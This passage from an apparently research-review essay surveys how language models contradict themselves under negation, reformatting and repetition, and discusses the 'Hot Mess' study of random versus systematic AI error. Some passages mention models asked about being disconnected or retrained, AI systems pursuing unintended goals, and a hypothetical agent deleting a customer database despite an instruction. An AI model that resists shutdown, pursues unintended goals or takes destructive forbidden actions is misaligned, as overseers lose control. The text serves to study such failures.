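This gives some theoretical support to Sundaram and Alwar's conjecture that contradictory text produces contradictory models, though only when the style of a text is a clue to what its author thinks. Dragonevskiy considers the objection that a model is right to use such clues. He agrees that they are good evidence about who wrote a text, but says that the style of a user's question is no evidence about $p$. In his view, the fault is that developers train the model to imitate authors and then use it to answer questions.

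Before any training, he found that four small models were mostly coherent when every question had the same format. Their incoherence was too small to matter by the criterion he had set in advance. It was larger with negation and with changes of format. Between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average guaranteed profit was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.021 for the 3-billion version and 0.064 for the 7-billion version. Sundaram and Alwar proposed negation and translation as the two disturbances, so this result supports their proposal. But the two formats also offered different answers, so the change of language may not explain all of the incoherence between them.

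The first training experiment reduced incoherence dramatically, but two of the four runs went wrong. Their accuracy on questions that required a chain of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two ways in which training could fail like this: a model could give everything a probability of 0.5, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both satisfy a bookmaker test. He therefore added a penalty for being wrong about facts whose truth he knew:

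$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{guaranteed profit} + \mu\,(p - t)^2,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a statement, $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties. The table shows the average results of ten runs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

| Measure | Before training | Task loss only | All three terms |
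|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of reasoning | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Training for the task alone made the model more accurate but slightly less coherent. The full method made it much more coherent with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty for factual errors explains part of the improvement on negation, since it reduced the guaranteed profit to 0.118 without any bookmaker. It did not reduce the profit across formats, so the improvement there came from the bookmaker's penalty.

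The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a small model from a different family, and mostly carried over to a way of expressing negation that the model had not been trained on. It was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where one run in four collapsed. Changing the strength of the penalties prevented this in four further runs, but the same settings may not suit a much larger model. *From Drift to Coherence* instead trained models to reduce the drift in their probabilities as they repeatedly resampled their answers. This made them more coherent on multiple-choice questions without reducing their accuracy.

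Dragonevskiy's original measurements also show why a low incoherence score can be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on his main measure, but it was nearly certain of almost everything, including statements about invented people and objects. SmolLM3, a small model from another family, was correctly more confident about real subjects than invented ones. Dragonevskiy does not claim that his method prevents factual errors in general. A model that treated a flat Earth as true, and accepted everything that followed from this, would still be coherent, so a bookmaker could not guarantee a profit by betting against it.

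## Contradiction and falsehood in recent models

One slip is enough to meet Sundaram and Alwar's definitions, so the models of 2025 and 2026 unsurprisingly still meet them. Since the founding study, models may have changed in how often they contradict themselves, how often they are wrong, and how small a change to a question, if any, is needed to alter their answers.

### Ten identical questions

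In *Unstable Intelligence* (*Rutgers Business Review*), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles published since 2021. An invented example would be that free delivery makes customers more loyal. For each hypothesis, they asked ChatGPT ten times in identical words whether it was true or false, and checked the answers against the articles' findings. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

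| Answers over ten runs | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Right sometimes | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong every time | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In 2025, GPT-5 mini gave contradictory answers on 13.2% of the hypotheses, a third less often than GPT-3.5 had. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that 27.1% of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer, and they present this as poor consistency. However, for slightly more than half of those hypotheses, all ten answers were wrong, which is perfectly consistent.

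Its steadiness is not much to its credit, though. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, so it usually answered "true" whatever the evidence. If $u$ is the share of unsupported hypotheses, its mistakes on them make up $0.836u$ of all its answers. It was wrong 20% of the time overall, so

$$0.836u \le 0.20,$$

and $u$ is at most 24%. Someone who answered "true" to everything would therefore have been right at least 76% of the time, against GPT-5 mini's 80%, and would never have contradicted himself.

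The task is also an odd test of reasoning, since nobody can deduce a consumer study's result from its hypothesis. No people answered the questions, so the results can't show whether marketing professors would do better or change their answers less often.

### A neutral sentence before the question

Repeating a question shows only the answers that one wording produces. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) changed the wording slightly by putting a short, irrelevant sentence before the question. They had GPT-4.1 write these sentences and told it to stay on the general topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

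The researchers collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 answers to versions with an added sentence. Their score compares the two sets:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - D(P, P'),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, $P'$ is the distribution with the added sentences, and $D$ is a measure of the distance between them, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They used a fairly technical distance, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose a model answers A 24 times and B 6 times without the extra sentence, and each of them 15 times with it. The share of A has fallen from 80% to 50%, so the distance is 0.3 and the consistency is 0.7.

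This notion of consistency differs from Sundaram and Alwar's definition. A model that chose between A and B by tossing a coin, with or without the extra sentence, would have the same distribution both times and score close to 1.

Wu and colleagues ran 16 models on six tests. The models were three versions of GPT-4.1, two of Gemini 2.5, three of Gemma 3, five of Llama 3 and three of Mistral. They ran another ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only the statistics test. Developers have since released better models than any of these.

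The main question was whether consistent answers are more often correct. The table shows how well three signals separated correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over the 16 models. A value of 1 means correct answers always scored higher than incorrect ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Consistency after a neutral sentence | Agreement when repeated | Model's stated confidence |
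|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Facts in short biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Obscure facts | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

Consistency predicts correctness very well in arithmetic but only slightly in statistics. Most of the benefit comes from asking more than once, and the neutral sentence adds a little. A model's stated confidence is close to useless, because it is often near certainty even when the answer is wrong.

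The result for statistics was poor overall but varied widely between models. The figure was 0.753 for GPT-4.1 but 0.494 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose consistency did not predict correctness. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that many models answered consistently but wrongly, perhaps because the models share a misconception. They also found programming problems that models usually solved but answered less consistently after a neutral sentence. They call these problems "brittle" and suspect that the models had memorised them. However, they used the median level of consistency to separate brittle problems from secure ones, so some would count as brittle however consistent the models became.

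The researchers also tried rewording each question, and report that this predicted correctness less well than repeating it. Their figures for rewording look unreliable, because on the arithmetic problems they are exactly 0.020 below the figures for repetition in all 16 models. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount 16 times, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about rewording from this comparison.

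Another result is more relevant to Sundaram and Alwar's analogy of a pencil balanced on its point. To check that the added sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues counted each model's correct answers to the statistics questions with and without them. All 26 models did about as well either way, with differences centred close to zero. They did better on some questions with the extra sentence and worse on others, partly by chance. If their good scores had been as precarious as the pencil, sentences that changed individual answers should have lowered the total too.

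### Reordered options and typing errors

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tests how well six methods show what a model knows. One method uses the probability of the model's answer, another uses the confidence the model reports, and a third adds "none of the above" to the answer options. The researchers altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, by inserting extra spaces, adding typing errors and shuffling the options. They stress that they were testing the methods and not the consistency of the models.

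But they report how often a model kept its answer after each change. The table gives the results for three small models on school and university questions. It includes only questions that the model knew both times, according to the first method.

| Change | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Typing errors | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| Shuffled options | 66% | 74% | 10% |

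The models handled untidy typing well, but all three changed many answers when the order of the options changed. OLMo's 10% is lower than the 25% it would have reached by choosing at random among four options. It may have been choosing by position and ignoring the options' content.

The methods themselves did poorly. Two of them, the confidence question and "none of the above", gave the same result on whether Mistral knew the answer for 54% of the school and university questions, but for only 7% of questions about everyday situations. Another method is to ask the model whether it needs more information. Its consistency score was 0.74 when the researchers added extra spaces, but 0.04 when they instead first showed Mistral a solved example in which the reply was "no", probably because Mistral copied the "no". The methods were not always more reliable with larger models, and with some of them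 the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than versions with 1 or 3 billion.

This makes the formula $Bp \land B\neg p$ harder to apply than it looks. If one method indicates that a model knows the answer and another indicates that it doesn't, the contradiction may come from a difference between the methods, not from the model's beliefs.

### Negation and translation

Negation was the first of the two changes in the founding study, and recent models still handle it badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) turned questions into negative ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer. They took the questions from six existing tests of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and image understanding, and negated them in four ways, including with "never" and "by no means". They asked each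 version separately and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in the original form.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

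A model that answers "Madrid" to both versions has asserted a statement and its negation, which is the inconsistency that Sundaram and Alwar described. GPT-5.6 Luna did this on about half of the questions it had answered correctly. Neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, so the strongest ones may do better. But general ability does not guarantee consistency, because both commercial models answered more of the original questions correctly than the largest Gemma and still repeated their answers more often after negation.

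Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding what the speaker meant. Hardly anyone asks what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a slip without having contradictory beliefs about Madrid. This explanation fits the logic tests less well, because the wording matters more there and Luna kept its answer even more often than it did on factual questions.

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internal workings of four open models in cases where negation had succeeded. The word "not" shifted a model's internal numbers in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted this shift from one of the Gemma models, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift's two main effects are to weaken the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and to strengthen a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as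 "Paris".

This procedure can go wrong in two ways. If the model is very confident in Madrid, the weakening may not be enough, and the open models did repeat their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. The model's favourite alternative may also be the answer that the question rules out. A model that favours Paris will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain, but badly when asked the same about France.

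According to earlier research that Yoon and colleagues cite, people first call the original meaning to mind and then use it to work out what to exclude, so knowing that Madrid is the capital helps them. No people answered these questions, so the comparison is indirect, but it is better evidence than Sundaram and Alwar's own questionnaire for their view that models have a different kind of rationality. The difference is in how respondents reach an answer, and it could exist even between two respondents with identical scores.

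However, the word "unstable" doesn't suit this failure. Wu and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a question tends not to change a correct answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that adding "not" tends not to change a confident one. Both results could occur because a model keeps an answer it strongly favours when the question changes, whether or not it should. A user who took steadiness as a sign of truth would be badly misled in the second case, though not in the first.

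Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures with a training method that requires a larger change in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer. The method harmed the models' general abilities less than ordinary further training did.

Translation seems to worsen models' answers less than negation does, although there is less evidence about translation. When researchers gave three chatbots the card task in three languages, only ChatGPT failed to outperform people, and only in Russian. The task tests reasoning, so a model might still answer a factual question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

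### Larger and later models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024, *Nature*) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, were less sensitive to how a question was phrased, though phrasing still mattered for some easy and some difficult questions. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones tended to give wrong answers that looked sensible. People checking these answers frequently missed the mistakes.

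Models have continued to become more consistent, at least under changes that should not affect their answers. Wu and colleagues plotted the consistency of 26 models on the statistics test by release date, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found a rising trend, though even the strongest models were not perfectly stable. Cicek and colleagues' results suggest the same improvement, but they compared only two models.

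Progress on negation is less clear. Size helped within the Gemma 3 family, where repetition fell from 60.9% in the smallest model to 37.4% in the largest. But GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answers about as often as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The comparison isn't exact, because each model was tested only on negated versions of questions it had answered correctly. Still, a user of a 2026 model has more reason to worry about negation than about typing errors.

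### How often models guess

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also found that later models answer when they should decline. This concerns falsehood more than contradiction, but the two are connected, because a model that lacks a fact and guesses will often guess differently the next time. That is presumably why inconsistent answers to Wu and colleagues' obscure questions were so often wrong.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this kind of guessing. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 both on the firm's overall index and in the number of factual questions answered correctly. Yet when Astra could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time. In October the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

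The firm calls this the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions declined}}.$$

The formula doesn't include correct answers. Suppose a man knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses the other ten wrongly. His rate is 100%. A woman who knows ten answers, guesses nine wrongly and declines the remaining 81 has a rate of 10%. Her rate is a tenth of his, although she gives only one fewer wrong answer.

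To get from the rate to the overall error, we multiply it by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If $a$ is the share answered correctly and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then

$$\text{net score} = a - h(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\text{net score} + h}{1 + h}.$$

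Carbon had a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 had 48. The next table gives the calculated results, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers but also more than three times as many false ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which may be little in a quiz but serious in a pharmacy. On these figures, Opus 5.5 is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

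The same calculation isn't possible for GPT-6.2 Astra without its exact accuracy. If it answered two thirds of the questions correctly, which is plausible for a model ranked second in factual knowledge, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly.

A low rate doesn't prove quality either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. It presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, and it probably couldn't answer many. Declining that often on a factual test is like answering 3 to every item on the PEUBI.

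Companies also use the same name for different measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2%. The 51% and 2% figures can't both measure the same thing. The fall from 92% to 51% is more informative, because one firm measured both models on the same test.

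The best models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the highest net score at the time was 13. Carbon scored 54 less than a year later, on a revised version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The questions are still difficult, so the results don't show how often a model is wrong about everyday matters.

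Much of the difference between current models seems to be in how readily they answer "I don't know". Sundaram and Alwar's second premise, that models assert falsehoods, therefore fits GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 much better than it fits the two Gemini models, even though all four can answer many factual questions correctly.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

One might expect reasoning models to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Whether they do seems to depend on the question.

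Thinking for longer can't supply a fact that a model never learned. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the factual test at "high" effort and 43 at the next level up. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at one effort level and 68% at the highest. Reasoning might still help a model notice when it doesn't know an answer and should decline, but at maximum effort GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

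Reasoning helps more with problems that a model can work out, such as Avena and colleagues' disguised probability puzzles. It might also have helped with Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems. They told models to give only the final number, and a sentence about tourists might have been less likely to throw off a model that had written out its working. Some of the newer models that they tested on statistics reason before answering, but the newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the rising trend can't show what reasoning contributed.

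Reasoning can also leave a model less consistent from one task to another, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment on Moore's paradox.

Reasoning might make the most difference on negated questions. A model that first writes "the capital of Spain is Madrid, so the answer must be some other city" uses the original answer to decide what to exclude, as people reportedly do. It no longer has to rely on suppressing "Madrid" by just the right amount. To test this, researchers could give one model the same negated questions with reasoning on and off, and count how often it repeats the original answer. They should also ask the model whether it took the "not" for a mistake, because more reasoning could equally well lead it to conclude that nobody would ask such a question on purpose.

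## Separating random from systematic error

Two models can be wrong equally often even if one gives the same wrong answer on every run and the other gives a different answer each time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted how often answers changed over ten runs, but their count doesn't measure how much of a model's total error comes from these changes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure that separates random from systematic error. Most of the team came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by behaving erratically, without any particular goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later joined the study, had conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess" theory, after the slang for someone in complete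 disarray.

### How the split works

Suppose a model answers the same numerical question many times. Let $y$ be the true value, $f$ the answer on one run and $\bar f$ the average answer over all runs. The mistake on one run, $f - y$, is the sum of $f - \bar f$ and $\bar f - y$. Squaring this sum and averaging over the runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2] + 2(\bar f-y)\,\mathbb{E}[f-\bar f] + (\bar f-y)^2.$$

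The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average always cancel out. The first term is the variance, which measures how widely the answers scatter. The last is the square of the bias, which is the distance between the average answer and the truth. So

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The table applies these formulas to four imaginary models. The true value is 10.

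| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 8, 12, 12, 12 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model that always answers 8 scores 0 because its error is entirely systematic. The model that alternates between 6 and 14 scores 1 because its answers are right on average. The model that is never more than 0.1 from the truth also scores 1, because its small error is all random. The measure depends on the composition of the error and not on its size. It is undefined for a model that is always exactly right, because the total error it divides by is zero.

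The arithmetic is even simpler when a model can only pass or fail. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model passes a test with probability $p$. Its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error incoherence on that test is just $p$, the pass rate. For a set of equally weighted tests, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

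If we pick one failure at random from all the runs and repeat that test, the formula gives the probability that the model will pass. Failures nearly always recur when error incoherence is close to 0 and nearly always go away when it is close to 1.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version that replaces squared distance with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This version penalizes confident mistakes more heavily but splits into bias and variance in the same way. The squared-distance version produced the same general trends.

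### Thirty runs of every question

Hägele and colleagues studied the leading models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model and also trained their own small networks. The sources of variation differed between the tasks, as the table shows.

| Task | What it involved | What changed between runs |
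|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | The random draw and the solved examples before the question |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 500 repairs to real software, which automatic tests then checked | The random draw |
| Safety questions | Questions on matters such as being disconnected or retrained | The random draw |
| Imitating an optimiser | Finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function | The starting point |

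On GPQA and MMLU, each model answered three times after each of ten sets of solved examples. Some of the variance therefore comes from the different examples, and would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The leading models could also indicate uncertainty by giving a probability for each option instead of picking one answer.

Hägele and colleagues trained the small networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, on 20,000 paths produced by a simple program that moves downhill in small steps. They wanted to find out whether a network first learns where the bottom is or how to get there reliably. Each network learned to predict the program's next step, and then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The networks always chose the most probable token, so a second run from the same point would normally have followed the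 same path. "Variance" in this experiment therefore means scatter between starting points.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The clearest result is from Hägele and colleagues, who found that error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every leading model they measured. They sorted questions by how much the model wrote before answering, divided them into equal groups and calculated incoherence for each group. On the software repairs, incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. Failures after long reasoning were thus more likely to disappear on another run than failures after short reasoning.

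Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. On the software repairs, o4-mini started higher than o3-mini but rose less steeply.

Results on the safety questions were noisier, and Hägele and colleagues left out multiple-choice sets that showed no noticeable trend. When they let models reply without answer options, they could measure only how much the replies differed, because there was no single correct text to compare them with. With a few exceptions, the replies varied more after longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options in nearly every sample on a question about being disconnected.

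One possible explanation is that models write more about harder questions, which fits the drop in accuracy as reasoning grew longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at that question's median length. The longer runs had substantially higher error incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

By contrast, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets customers give a model more room to reason, increased accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The results therefore don't support cutting a model's reasoning short to make its errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", but the count had no clear relationship with error incoherence on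 GPQA, and on MMLU the two rose together.

### Larger models and mixed results

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models had lower error in every group, and error fell fastest on the hardest questions. Error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

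The fall in error incoherence on easy questions may partly reflect which errors remain. Suppose a small model fails 20 of 100 easy questions about half the time and another five every time. The sum of its variances is $20 \times 0.25 = 5$ and the sum of its errors is $20 \times 0.5 + 5 = 15$, so its error incoherence is 0.33. A larger model that always answers the first 20 correctly but still always fails the other five has an error incoherence of 0. Its remaining errors may be misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key, but the study's calculations assume that the key has no mistakes.

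In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as networks got larger, so error incoherence rose with size. After a certain number of steps, the smallest networks could no longer follow the right path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance down. A network stuck in the wrong place can therefore look more coherent than one that is still improving.

The study also included the survey that Sohl-Dickstein had first published with his conjecture. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

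This is weak support for the conjecture. We can learn little about language models from eleven people's impressions of companies and animals, and the survey asked how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which is different from error incoherence. A firm with many conflicting departments might rank low on that question even if it made few mistakes.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

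If errors are random, asking several times and averaging the answers should help. The variance of an average of $n$ independent runs is the variance of one run divided by $n$, while the bias stays the same. Error incoherence therefore becomes

$$\frac{\text{variance}/n}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}/n}.$$

The model that answered 8, 12, 12 and 12 when the true value was 10 had a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Averaging four runs reduces its error from 4 to 1.75 and its error incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Averaging 32 runs reduces them to about 1.09 and 0.09. Averaging more runs cannot bring the error below 1, because the average approaches 11 rather than 10.

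Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. As the theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world. For example, averaging over later attempts can't undo a first attempt that deletes files.

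Voting works differently from averaging and can make results worse. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took 20 answers per question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers often concentrated on a single option, more so in larger models and in reasoning models.

They summarise the effect of voting with a margin,

$$\Delta = a - \kappa(1-a),$$

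where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the question and $\kappa$ is the share of its wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are split evenly among three options, the margin is $0.4 - 0.6/3 = 0.2$, and more votes make the correct answer more likely to win. If they all fall on one option, the margin is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The model's accuracy on a single run is the same in both cases.

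Shen and Yao's results seem to conflict with the finding that errors on hard questions become less consistent, or at least no more consistent, as models grow, but both could hold because Shen and Yao examined only questions on which the vote failed. This excludes questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong, which contribute a great deal to error incoherence. A larger model could make more of these occasional mistakes, as a share of its total error, and still repeat the same wrong answer more often on the questions it usually gets wrong.

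Reasoning for longer doesn't always correct a wrong answer either. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model repeated it after reasoning in 26% of cases on a general knowledge test and 62% on a test about stories. In *self-evaluation*, where a model judges answers, more computation steadily reduced the variance in how models ranked answers, but some bias remained, according to *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026).

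### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post written soon after the study appeared, objects that the name invites confusion with the word's ordinary meaning. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model is almost always right, so nobody would ordinarily call it incoherent, yet its error incoherence is practically 1. That score is no reason to think that the model couldn't pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

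A measure based on the amount of variation avoids the first of these oddities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is its success rate over repeated runs. This equals $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p(1-p)$ is the variance. The table compares the two measures for a single task.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Error incoherence |
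|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

As the success rate climbs from 50% to 99%, the agent becomes much more consistent, but its error incoherence nearly doubles. Consistency is the more useful measure for deciding whether to rely on the agent. Error incoherence is better suited to Hägele and colleagues' question of what the remaining failures look like. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen. Their overall reliability score also covers qualities such as fault tolerance and well-judged confidence, so this result isn't about consistency alone.

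In a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a member of the research team agreed that the name "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The researcher also distinguished the measure from making few mistakes and from making closely related mistakes within a single run, both of which people might call coherence. The team later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper and toned down its public summary.

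Sohl-Dickstein also replied to the criticism, apologising for the hastily written summary but defending the study. He accepted that, under the definition, a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as coherent. On the nearly perfect model, he argued that random errors are better than systematic ones. If such a model pursued an unintended goal, different copies of it would probably not pursue the same one, and a single copy would probably not pursue it for long. He made an exception for harmful goals that developers train into a model by mistake, because those would produce systematic errors.

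This reply is reasonable, but a low success rate at harming people is reassuring only if harm requires many consistent steps, and incoherent errors on science questions are far from being evidence about whether it does. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known correct answers to calculate bias, and they acknowledge that hidden or open-ended goals are much harder to measure.

The forum post also objects to the study's emphasis on larger models being less coherent, since error incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most comparisons. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three settings (the survey and the small networks). The only setting that used real language models gave mixed results. The evidence on size therefore supports little more than his cautious summary that making models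 more capable doesn't reliably make their errors more systematic.

The small networks' bias is also a poor model of an AI system with the wrong goal. A network that misses the bottom of the bowl lacks skill, and nothing suggests that it had a different target. Sohl-Dickstein replied that regularities in small systems often extend to much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. They do often extend, but that doesn't show that a lack of skill and a wrong goal would produce the same regularities.

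### Other explanations for the effect of length

The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors has held up better against the criticism, but its cause is uncertain. Comparing long and short runs of the same question rules out differences in question difficulty as the cause, but not the possibility that more answers become defensible as arguments get longer.

Suppose a two-line argument makes option A look right, but it takes ten lines to make B or C look right. Runs that stop after two lines will nearly all choose A, and longer runs will be split among the three. Any reasoner, human or machine, would show this pattern, because it comes from the question. A model might also write more because it is already undecided. Either explanation fits the results for reasoning budgets better than the idea that length itself makes errors less consistent, since the errors of models with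 more room to reason were slightly more consistent.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by stopping the same run at several points and asking for an answer each time. If the answers scatter more as the reasoning continues, length may be contributing to the scatter. If the runs that end up long already disagree after two lines, the inconsistency was present before the reasoning grew long. Human volunteers could also write arguments of fixed lengths for the same questions, to show how many different answers each length can support.

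Another objection is that a single figure combines failures with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database while tidying a company's files. It may have read an instruction to leave the database alone and lost track of it after hours of work. It may never have checked whether the database was in use. Or it may have weighed the instruction and gone ahead anyway. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion would probably prevent only the first failure, while prompting the agent to check would help with the second. If neither works, the fault more likely lies in how the agent weighs one aim against another.

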